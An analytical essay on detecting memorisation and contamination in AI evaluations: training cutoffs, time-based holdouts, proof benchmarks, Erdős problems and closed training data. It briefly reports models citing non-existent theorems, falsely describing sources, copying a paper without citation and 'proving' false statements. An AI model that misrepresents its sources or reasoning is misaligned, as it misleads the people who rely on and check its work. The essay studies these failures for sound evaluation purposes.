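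Developers usually state a single cutoff date, but some training data may be more recent. OpenAI gave GPT-4's cutoff as September 2021 but acknowledged that the model had also trained on a small amount of later data. Problems published after the model's release are a safer choice. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that the release date is a firm upper limit on the cutoff for open-weight models, but is less reliable for API-only models. A developer could update such a model after release.

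MathArena reduces this risk by testing models soon after each competition. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report running the tests within hours or at most a few days, and argue that developers need much longer to add new data to a model.

Researchers can also estimate a cutoff from a model's behaviour. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various open models predicted each version. They call the month whose versions a model predicts best its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For the Pythia models this was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data.

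The RedPajama models were trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in their training data were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from web crawls, because new crawls also pick up old copies of pages, and deduplication filters miss versions with small differences.

An effective cutoff is a poor guide to which problems are new. It is the date that the training text matches best, but the training text can also include later material. The RedPajama models, for example, trained on nearly four years of Wikipedia text from after their effective cutoff. Someone who estimated a closed model's cutoff this way and chose problems from the following year could easily pick ones the model had trained on.

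### Drops in scores after the cutoff

The first evidence from problems with known publication dates was informal. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He posted that on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, GPT-4 had solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested whether models had memorised solutions to about 8,100 CodeForces problems and 840 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A model that had memorised solutions should do better on problems with more mentions, but only among problems published before its training cutoff.

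The table shows how the odds of success changed with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions. A value of 1.045 means the odds rose by 4.5 per cent, and a value of 1 means they did not change.

| Problems | Model | Before September 2021 | After September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeForces | GPT-4 | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| CodeForces | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| Project Euler | GPT-4 | 1.478 | no problems solved |
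| Project Euler | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.277 | no problems solved |

On CodeForces, GPT-4 did no better on popular problems than on less popular ones if they were published after the cutoff. If popular problems were simply easier or more clearly written, it should also have done better on these. The Project Euler results are weaker evidence because neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer problems, so nobody can tell whether mentions would have helped. The newer problems also had less time to collect mentions before Roberts and colleagues counted them.

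The value of 1.014 for GPT-3.5 Turbo after the cutoff could be due to chance. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been trained on more of the later problems than GPT-4 was. Both models did worse on harder problems before and after the cutoff, as human programmers do, so memorisation can't fully explain their scores.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. Each problem is labelled with its contest date, so anyone can test a model only on problems from after its cutoff. On LeetCode problems, DeepSeek's model did much worse on those from September 2023 onward, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems from November 2023 onward, around its stated cutoff, and the scores of Mistral's Codestral dropped on problems from after January 2024.

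Those staggered dates are better evidence of contamination than any single drop, because a sudden increase in the difficulty of LeetCode's problems should have affected all three models at the same time. But *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes work on programming problems in which scores sometimes rose after the cutoff. Newer problems may be easier, which could hide the effect of contamination.

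### Separating contamination from harder problems

Comparing two models with different cutoffs can show how much of a drop comes from harder problems. Suppose that both models take the same two tests, one made of problems from 2024 and the other of problems from 2026. Model A's training ended in 2025, so it may have trained on the old problems. Model B's training ended in 2023, so it can't have trained on either set. The scores are invented:

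| Model | Old problems | New problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which may have trained on the old problems | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| B, which trained on neither set | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

Model B's drop can't come from contamination, so we can use it to estimate how much harder the new problems are. Subtracting it from Model A's drop leaves the part that harder problems don't explain:

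$$(70 - 45) - (50 - 40) = 15 \text{ points}$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares only the drops, so it doesn't matter that Model A is better overall. But it assumes that harder problems would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. Suppose Model B had scored 20 per cent on the old problems and 10 per cent on the new ones. The calculation would still give 15 points, but Model B would have lost half its score and Model A only about a third. In that case, harder problems alone might explain both drops.

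Small tests also make the estimate unreliable. If each set had 30 problems and all the results were independent, the standard error of the 15-point estimate would be about 18 points, so the estimate could easily be due to chance. With 400 problems in each set, the standard error would be about 5 points. Even then, the estimate would be an average, so it wouldn't show which of the old problems Model A had memorised, or whether it had memorised their solutions or only their answers.

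Researchers can also compare one model's scores across programming languages instead of comparing two models. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate was lower on problems published after its training cutoff, falling from 52.0 to 32.8 per cent in Java and from 35.8 to 21.6 per cent in Scala. It stayed about the same in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. Harder problems should have lowered the scores in all four languages, so this pattern suggests contamination. However, GPT-4o's scores in OCaml and Haskell were already low, so they had less room to fall.

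Human contestants can also serve as the comparison, because each year's problems are new to them. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, the American high-school competition, with the scores of equally ranked people in the two years. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

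### Completing old questions but not new ones

A completion test can show more directly whether a model knows particular problems. It gives the model the start of a text and checks whether the model produces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first part of mathematics problems and counted how often they completed the question exactly. It compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. MATH-500 is an older set of competition problems, while AIME 2025 and the version of LiveMathBench used in the paper appeared after the models' release. The table gives the percentage of questions completed exactly.

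| Test | Qwen, given 60% | Llama, given 60% | Qwen, given 80% | Llama, given 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When the models were given 60 per cent of each question, Qwen completed over half of MATH-500 but none of the new problems. The obvious explanation is that the old questions were in its training data. When given 80 per cent, both models also completed a few of the new questions, which they can't have memorised. Competition problems often end in a standard way, such as by asking for m + n when the answer is a fraction m/n. The new problems therefore show how many completions to expect without memorisation, a baseline for judging the results on the old ones.

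Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions when given only 60 per cent of each question, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. On the new LiveMathBench problems, Qwen answered 2.0 per cent correctly and Llama 1.0 per cent.

These results are strong evidence that Qwen had memorised the questions but weaker evidence that it had memorised explanations. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size, was given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" It then worked through the problem and correctly answered 7. The model may have recalled the question and then constructed the solution itself, by counting the divisors of 24 that are greater than 1 (2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24).

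### Older copies of new problems

Competition organisers try to write original problems, but they can't check everything posted online. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of problems from the 2025 competitions. They found similar problems for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems.

The first AIME problem asked for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Someone had already asked on the question site Quora in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. To solve it, we can write

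$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$$

so b + 7 has to divide 56. With b greater than 9, it can only be 28 or 56, which makes b equal to 21 or 49, and the answer 70. A model that had trained on a good reply to the Quora question could recite nearly the whole explanation, even though the competition took place after its cutoff.

Other matches were looser. Another AIME problem and its older match both ask when one expression in n divides another, but the expressions are different. Both can be solved by dividing and looking at the remainder.

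Balunovic and colleagues note that these eight problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. That seems reasonable for ranking models, since any good model would probably solve the easy problems anyway. But the date of the competition can't show whether a model recited its explanation of one of the eight. There may also be more than eight, since that count comes from a single search. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for three-quarters of their CodeForces problems, which suggests that older equivalents are common in programming too.

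### Grading the proof

A correct final answer may come with a bad explanation or none, so a test of explanations has to grade the reasoning. In 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91.3 per cent on MathArena's four main competitions with numerical answers. On that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which requires proofs, it scored 16 points out of 42 (38 per cent), below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

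The olympiad problems were also harder, so the grading doesn't explain all of this gap. But the judges found faults that a check of final answers would have missed. Grok 4 often gave an answer with hardly any justification, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't find a proof, it often cited theorems that don't exist. Two judges marked each proof without knowing which model had written it, and they gave points for partial progress. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and picked its own best one to be marked. A judge who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would probably have been below 10 per cent without this selection.

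Proof scores then rose quickly. The table gives the highest score MathArena reported for each of three competitions, up to May 2026. The Putnam is for North American undergraduates, and USAMO is the American olympiad for high-school students.

| Competition | Top score | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| IMO, July 2025 | GPT-5, 38% | MathArena's judges |
| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, 86% | the official jury |
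| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.5, 98% | language models, with human review |

Only the Putnam score comes from the competition's own graders. The model worked inside a larger system for writing proofs, and its score would have put it among the top three human participants. The Putnam jury knew that a language model had written the proofs. MathArena also entered model-written proofs in the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for undergraduates, without the jury knowing that a model had written them.

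The USAMO score needs more caution because OpenAI published GPT-5.5's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, in April 2026, a month after the competition. The model's training data may have ended long before its release, but the release date alone doesn't rule out contamination.

Language model graders can also distort scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's USAMO proofs 66 per cent, but the final score after human review was 47 per cent. It gave its own proofs 86 per cent, but the final score was 74 per cent. MathArena combined the judgments of three models and had people check every solution, so its published scores should be much more reliable than those of a single model.

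Another MathArena test, BrokenArXiv, checks whether models notice when no valid proof exists. It takes a result from a recent research paper, makes it false, for example by reversing an implication, and asks the model to prove it. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 38 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in fewer than 5 per cent. The test is similar to changing the weight of the bolt in the floating ice, because a small change to the question should reverse the answer. Failing it shows that a model can write something that looks like a proof of a false statement, but it doesn't show that the model recited anything, since the model may just be agreeing with the user.

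### A new question with an old explanation

Even if all the conditions hold, only the question is guaranteed to be new. The training data may still contain the explanation, because many textbooks could describe the method that solves the problem.

Suppose nobody had asked why solid gallium floats until after a model's cutoff, and the model then answered with version (d) of the ice explanation. It couldn't have copied an answer about gallium. But it could have taken the argument that bonds create an open structure, which lowers density, from any textbook that explains why ice floats. It would then have had to work out only how the argument applies to gallium.

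A question about a substance made after the training cutoff can still have an answer that appears in the training data. If chemists made a new alloy next year and measured its density as a solid and as a liquid, no model trained today could have read about it. But if a question supplied those densities and asked why the solid floats in the liquid, the stock explanation that the solid is less dense would still answer it.

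Wu and colleagues used a program to generate random arithmetic problems, such as a long sum of squares and fractions, after the models' release. Each calculation is very unlikely to have been written down before, but every step uses rules taught at school, so the problems are an extreme case of new questions that need only an old method. The accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell steadily as the number of steps increased, as we would expect if they were working through the steps and sometimes making mistakes. The problems are good for ruling out memorised answers, but they don't test whether a model can come up with a method.

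Balunovic and colleagues argue that competition problems require new high-level strategies, unlike tests that only change the details of old problems. Some of their own results suggest that this isn't always true. Most correct solutions to the geometry problems placed the figure on a coordinate grid and calculated the answer by brute force, and even weaker models could solve the simpler problems this way. A model can therefore use a standard technique to solve a problem that was designed around a new idea. The models also did better in algebra and number theory, where standard techniques often suffice, than in combinatorics.

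Graders can better judge whether a model constructed an argument itself if they mark where the method came from as well as whether the proof is correct. Before the test, experts could list every standard approach they know to each problem. A proof that followed one of these would be good evidence of problem-solving but weak evidence that the model had constructed the main argument.

Testers can also choose problems on which the standard method fails. In the ice example, the usual argument is that ice floats because it is less dense than water. But if someone seals a flat block of ice to the bottom of a tank and then fills the tank, the block stays down, because the upward push comes from water pressure on the underside and no water can get there. A model that recited the usual argument would wrongly predict that the block floats. This puzzle is fairly well known, so a real test would need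 a new case of the same kind.

MathArena's ArXivMath is an attempt to test models on problems published after their training cutoff. A language model writes questions based on the abstracts of new papers and checks, among other things, that the answers can't be derived from earlier work. A person then reviews the questions. GPT-5.5 answered 74 per cent of the 103 questions correctly. These checks make it less likely that a known result gives the answer, but researchers often get new results with established methods. The test also grades only the final answer, so it can't show whether the model had a good explanation.

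For another of its sets, Apex, MathArena tested the leading models in August 2025 on difficult problems from that year's competitions and kept the 12 that none of them solved. Those models had almost certainly trained on the standard textbooks, so what they learned from the textbooks wasn't enough to solve these problems. This doesn't prove that the problems need a new method, since a model can know the right method but fail to recognise that it applies, or make a mistake in the calculation.

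By May 2026, the best score on Apex was 80 per cent. The newer models may have found arguments that the earlier ones couldn't, but some may have trained on the problems and their solutions, which had been public for at least nine months by then. A better-controlled test would use an older model to screen problems on the day they came out and immediately give the ones it failed to a stronger model that had already finished training.

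## Open problems and unpublished proofs

Competition problems always have a known solution, and a standard technique often leads to it. Research mathematics is a harder test. If a model proves a statement that nobody has proved in public, it can't have recited a published proof of it. A proof is also an explanation that experts can check line by line. But it's hard to establish that no earlier proof exists.

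### Proofs kept back by their authors

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had a proof of each, roughly five pages or less, that had never appeared online or in a talk. They encrypted the proofs on 5 February 2026 and released them on 13 February so that anyone could try the questions in between. Before choosing the ten, they tested language models on about 20 questions and dropped any for which the models found an earlier answer unknown to the question's author.

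Even so, a sketch of one proof was already online. Martin Hairer, who contributed Question 1, had posted it in a short note on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro's answer simply quoted the note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof.

In the team's own tests of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the best answers were correct or essentially correct for only two questions, and both questions were closely related to published work. Question 9, by Joe Kileel, extended a theorem he had published with colleagues in 2024. The model found the same equations as Kileel but gave a different proof that they worked.

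For Question 10, Tammy Kolda asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The model's method needed less computation than her own and used an idea she hadn't thought of. She searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec", which describes a calculation in the model's answer, and found the main idea in a 2016 paper. A search based only on her question could easily have missed that paper, because she wouldn't have known which method to look for. The best time to search the literature is therefore after the model has answered.

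Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *First Proof Second Batch*, using ten new problems whose contributors wrote down beforehand what was new in their proofs and how hard they thought the problems were. The organisers had dropped two other candidates after trying them on models. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and for the other, a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

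They then ran four systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems built on public models. About 30 expert referees graded the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. Correctness counted most, but the referees also assessed novelty and citations. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

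| Problem | Passing answers | Relation to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability | 3 | one resembled the contributors' unpublished proof; two resembled published arguments they didn't cite |
| 2, geometry | 3 | all adapted a published proof of a similar result |
| 3, probability | 1 | partly new, but missed the link to a known conjecture |
| 5, random processes | 1 | new argument, different from the contributors' |
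| 6, lattices | 2 | at least one used the contributors' general strategy |
| 7, topology | 4 | slightly different counterexamples |
| 9, combinatorics | 3 | three different answers, none the same as the contributors' |

### A new problem with a borrowed proof

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently published a proof about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He showed that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he altered the problem to let each triangle of the strip change shape, so his theorem no longer applied directly. A model would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its argument.

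All three successful systems translated it. One answer followed the paper line by line in places without citing it. That answer used the paper's terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and its labels B, T, D and H. Such arbitrary labels are strong evidence of copying, like the constant in the Quake function. The same answer contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees, so the system may have borrowed the first half and constructed much of the second.

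The systems had limited internet access and could fetch papers during the test, so the borrowing may not have come from training. Abouzaid and colleagues published the logs, which might show whether a system opened Schwartz's paper.

A model's citations are a poor guide to where its argument came from. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contained no such theorem, and the theorem was essentially the statement the model had been asked to prove.

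### Similar proofs without copying

On Problem 6, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used the same general strategy as the contributors, but one referee described its version as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The contributors' proof had never been online, so the model almost certainly didn't copy it. Most competent solvers may arrive at that strategy, or the model and the contributors may have drawn on the same earlier work. If the contributors had published their proof a year earlier, the model would have appeared to be reciting it.

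Problem 7 was whether a newly defined object could always be shrunk continuously to a point. Because the object was new, the training data could hardly have contained a discussion of it. All four systems correctly answered no and gave a counterexample. This is good evidence that they constructed their answers rather than recalled them, though the answers didn't need a new method. The contributor, Sucharit Sarkar, had said in advance that the object's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood the definition, and his team had found its own counterexample within a few hours.

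Problem 5 is better evidence that a system can construct a difficult argument. The task was to determine whether a randomly disturbed equation has at most one long-run statistical pattern. The usual methods fail because one term in the equation is too irregular, and the three contributors took four to five weeks to find a proof. ProofCouncil, a system developed mainly at ETH Zurich, found a different proof for $313. This proof used a known lemma in a new way and established a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, failed to solve the problem on its own.

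### Erdős problems with forgotten answers

First Proof's contributors at least knew that their own proofs were unpublished, whereas a problem that everyone believes to be open may have a published solution that people have forgotten.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023, Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, he originally meant the list for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved. "Open" on the site roughly meant that at least one mathematician had searched online for a solution and found none.

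SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found the solutions in the existing literature. According to Scientific American, the search began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about a problem and it gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

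These finds were useful to mathematicians, but they are evidence that the models searched well, not that they constructed proofs. They also show how much an ordinary literature search can miss, since some of the forgotten papers don't mention Erdős at all. Google's Gemini found the answer to problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose author didn't realise that the remark solved the problem.

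Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started a public record of AI contributions to these problems. Scientific American reported that, according to this record, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. Most of the help was literature search, but in many cases models had combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with mathematicians.

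Checking whether the same theorem is already in print is not enough to classify a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a complete published solution. Towards the other, it applies or combines known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. They note that even experts can find it hard to place a solution on this spectrum.

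### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Adamczewski and Bloom's paper presents a test from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. In August 2026, Bloom chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open on his site, which gave 68 conjectures for models to prove or disprove. Mathematicians had studied most of these heavily in recent decades, so they were much less likely than obscure problems to have an overlooked solution.

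The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. This check shows that a proof is correct, but not where the argument came from. If a model's training data contained a solution in English, the model could translate that solution into Lean.

Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access or human help but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

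Astra also disproved problem 1 in the official run, but that attempt cost $405 once Epoch AI applied the correct prices, so it didn't count. Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Different arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
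| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

The repeated solutions provide some evidence against recitation. Problem 126 concerns how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that a set of n numbers always gives at least about log n primes, and Erdős asked for a proof of any bound that grows faster. Astra found three proofs, with bounds that grow like n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). A model reciting one stored proof would be unlikely to produce three different arguments with different bounds. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that they have compared the repeated solutions only superficially.

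Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, shows how familiar the parts of a new proof can be. The conjecture says that any network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links between them contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. When k is 3, the only tree is two links that share a point. Any network with more than n/2 links contains this tree, because links that share no points use two points each.

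Astra's proof puts the n points in every possible order and counts how often the first point has a link to a later one. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each link can be used in two directions and the other end can be in any later position. If the network doesn't contain a particular tree with k points, an argument by induction shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

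$$2m\,(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\text{and so}\quad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

Any network with more links must therefore contain the tree. Counting the same thing in two ways and induction are both standard techniques. If no earlier version of this proof turns up, Astra constructed the explanation from parts it had learned.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Many of these solutions were among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. There is a record that an expert considered those problems open before OpenAI announced the solutions. The record doesn't cover the rest of the release, so each of the other proofs needs its own literature search.

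### How selection favours forgotten solutions

Most reports of AI proofs don't come from a fixed list of problems. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that people announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much earlier literature existed. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many.

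Unreported failures matter when judging where a verified proof came from, though they don't affect whether it is correct. Problems with forgotten solutions are easier for a model, so they will be overrepresented among its successes. Suppose a list contains 1,000 supposedly open problems, of which 20 have a forgotten solution. If a model can find or recall half of those solutions but can solve only 1 per cent of the other problems, it will solve about ten problems of each kind. About half of the solved problems will then have a forgotten solution, compared with 2 per cent of the whole list.

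If experts then search the literature for the method in each answer and find nine out of ten of the forgotten solutions, about 9 per cent of the answers that pass the search will still be for problems with a forgotten solution. The risk is much lower for famous problems. If only one problem in 1,000 had a forgotten solution and the other figures stayed the same, about 5 per cent of the answers would be for such problems before the search and 0.5 per cent after it. These figures are invented, but they show why a search that finds nothing leaves less doubt for the Erdős–Sós conjecture than for a problem few people have studied.

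Testing models on open problems chosen without regard to whether models can solve them would show how often they succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* does this with problems that one expert considers important, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does it with a random sample of conjectures made by human mathematicians.

### Ideas supplied in conversation

A literature search can't detect an idea that reached the model privately. For example, a user might suggest the decisive step, which the model then presents as part of a polished proof. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the people behind many announced results probably know a lot of mathematics and have not published their prompts, so nobody can tell how much they contributed.

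Conversations with models can also enter later training data. For the first batch of First Proof problems, the team turned off the option that let companies train on their chats, but understood that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, contributors could discuss their problems only with models whose providers agreed to keep no data. The organisers didn't try the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro beforehand because it wasn't available on those terms.

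First Proof asked members of the public who tried a further set of problems to share complete transcripts, which would show what people told the model during the work. The transcripts would not show what the model had learned from earlier conversations. In the Epoch AI test, the models worked without human guidance, which rules out help from people during the work.

### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

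Experts have to identify an argument's main idea before they can search the literature for it, and the way models write can make this difficult. First Proof's referees often found that answers explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. Tao makes the same complaint. He also reports that the Erdős site has dozens of AI-generated proofs and that no expert has yet vouched for a substantial number of them. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to check them.

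A Lean proof can be correct even if nobody understands it well enough to compare it with earlier work. Bloom considers Astra's proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases of that conjecture, and Adamczewski and Bloom expect it will take some time to work out how the new proof relates to the earlier proofs.

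## What cannot be checked when the training data is closed

Experts can compare a new proof with the published literature, but a model may also have learned from unpublished text. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading commercial models, so they have to rely on tests that use only the model.

### Three grades of access

The table shows which tests outsiders can run, depending on what a developer releases.

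| Test | Open data | Open weights only | API only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | yes | no | no |
| Semantic search | yes | no | no |
| Loss tests | yes | yes | rarely |
| Completion tests | yes | yes | yes, but refusals and filters can hide a memorised text |
| Removal and retraining | yes, at high cost | no | no |
| Time-based holdouts | yes, and anyone can check the dates | yes, with problems from after the release | yes, if the developer hasn't updated the model since |

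Both kinds of search need the training text, but a loss test needs only the model's weights, because anyone who has them can compute the probability of any paragraph. An API normally returns only the model's reply. Some services have also returned probabilities for tokens in the reply, but a loss test needs the probabilities of a text the tester chose.

Researchers with open weights can train a model further, but they can't remove a document from its original training. They could compare the gradient for a suspected textbook page with the gradient for the model's explanation. That would show how the model responds to the page, but not whether the page was in the corpus.

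Holdouts work at every level of access, but the safe period can start very late. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the latest date of training data collection as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on the EU market. A competition held in July 2026 would therefore not be a clean test of Astra.

### Evidence of presence and absence

Suppose a closed model explains an unusual derivation in 200 words that match a lecturer's web page exactly. A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the model probably trained on the page or a copy of it. Researchers who get commercial models to reproduce books rely on the same reasoning.

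The tester first needs to rule out two other possibilities. Unless the tester switched off web search, the service may have fetched the page while answering. Someone may also have posted the model's answer online, so that the page's text came from the model. An archived copy of the page from before the model's release would rule out this second possibility.

Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence. Let π be the probability that a text was in the corpus before any tests, and s the chance that the tests would find a trace of it if it was. If the tests never give false alarms, then after they find nothing,

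$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{no trace}) = \frac{(1-s)\,\pi}{(1-s)\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

An exact search of a complete open corpus might have a 99 per cent chance of finding a verbatim copy of an explanation if one is there. If the probability that the corpus contains a copy was 50 per cent before the search, finding nothing would lower it to 1 per cent. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance of finding a copy, the probability would fall only to 47 per cent.

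With a closed model, nobody outside the company can measure s, because that requires texts known to be in the corpus. When Hallinan and colleagues tested older OpenAI models on books, they used famous works that they presumed the models had trained on. Their text-only test worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o, which they interpret as a sign of improved privacy protection. But GPT-4o may have trained on just as many of the texts and reproduce them less often. If so, its failure to complete a passage is weaker evidence of absence than the same failure in an older model.

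An outsider can sometimes show that a text was probably in a closed corpus, but testing the model can't show that it was absent. They can rule out a text only if it was written after data collection ended, and even then the corpus could contain an older text that gives the same reasons.

### Training text that was never on the web

A web search is an imperfect substitute for searching a closed corpus. Some web pages never enter training. For example, OpenAI designs its crawler to respect site owners' instructions not to use their pages, and it filters out sites known for piracy. A web search also can't reach some training text, which is the bigger problem for tracing an explanation.

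OpenAI's crawled data for Astra dates from about March 2013 to May 2026, so it may include pages that their owners deleted years ago. The training data also includes more than a million hours of audio, partly as transcripts. At 150 words a minute, a million hours comes to 9 billion words. A transcript may be the only written record of a lecturer's explanation of why ice floats.

Private collections are even harder to trace. Where the EU form asks about commercial licences, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no, and explained that its partnerships may include access to unpublished material such as archives. It also obtained private datasets from other third parties, but didn't name the datasets or the partners. The summary doesn't mention licensed books. Court records give a clearer example. In June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had bought millions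 of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them into a private library, and had trained models on parts of its collection.

OpenAI may also train on people's conversations with ChatGPT and its programming assistant Codex, if their privacy settings allow it. A teacher who pastes an unpublished explanation into ChatGPT to check it could therefore be adding that explanation to the training data.

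OpenAI and its vendors also create training data for a wide variety of tasks, some of it with experienced professionals. The summary doesn't show whether this includes physics, but a physicist's worked solution would be useful training material. If a model recited one, the answer would have no match online, and it would look to everyone except the company and the physicist as if the model had worked it out.

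The last source is other models. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with unnamed internal and third-party models that may write examples of reasoning, among other things. If GPT-5.5 reworded a textbook's explanation and Astra later repeated the rewording, a semantic search of the web might find the textbook, but the text Astra learned from would be on OpenAI's servers.

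These sources make an unsuccessful web search weaker evidence that a model constructed its explanation. Suppose that the model is equally likely to have constructed or recited the explanation, that a search finds 80 per cent of sources that are online, and that constructed explanations never match anything. If every recited explanation came from an online source, finding no match would raise the probability of construction from 50 to 83 per cent. If only 60 per cent did, the search would find the source of 48 per cent of recited explanations, and the probability would rise only to 66 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies can supply the real ones.

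### Contamination checks that outsiders can't repeat

Developers often report that they removed test questions from their training data. Anthropic described its filter for Claude Opus 4.5 in enough detail for Spiesberger and colleagues to rebuild it. The rebuilt filter missed nearly all the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data, but they couldn't check what the original filter had missed in Claude's training data.

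Because Olmo 3's training data was public, outsiders could discover the ZebraLogic puzzles that Ai2's own decontamination had missed. A company with closed data could make the same mistake without anyone else noticing.

To verify a developer's claim that it filtered test questions out of its training data, a reader would need to know which tests the filter covered, its exact rules and thresholds, and how many documents it removed for each test. The developer could publish all of this without releasing any training text. Someone independent would also need to choose test questions and search for them in the finished corpus, including the post-training data.

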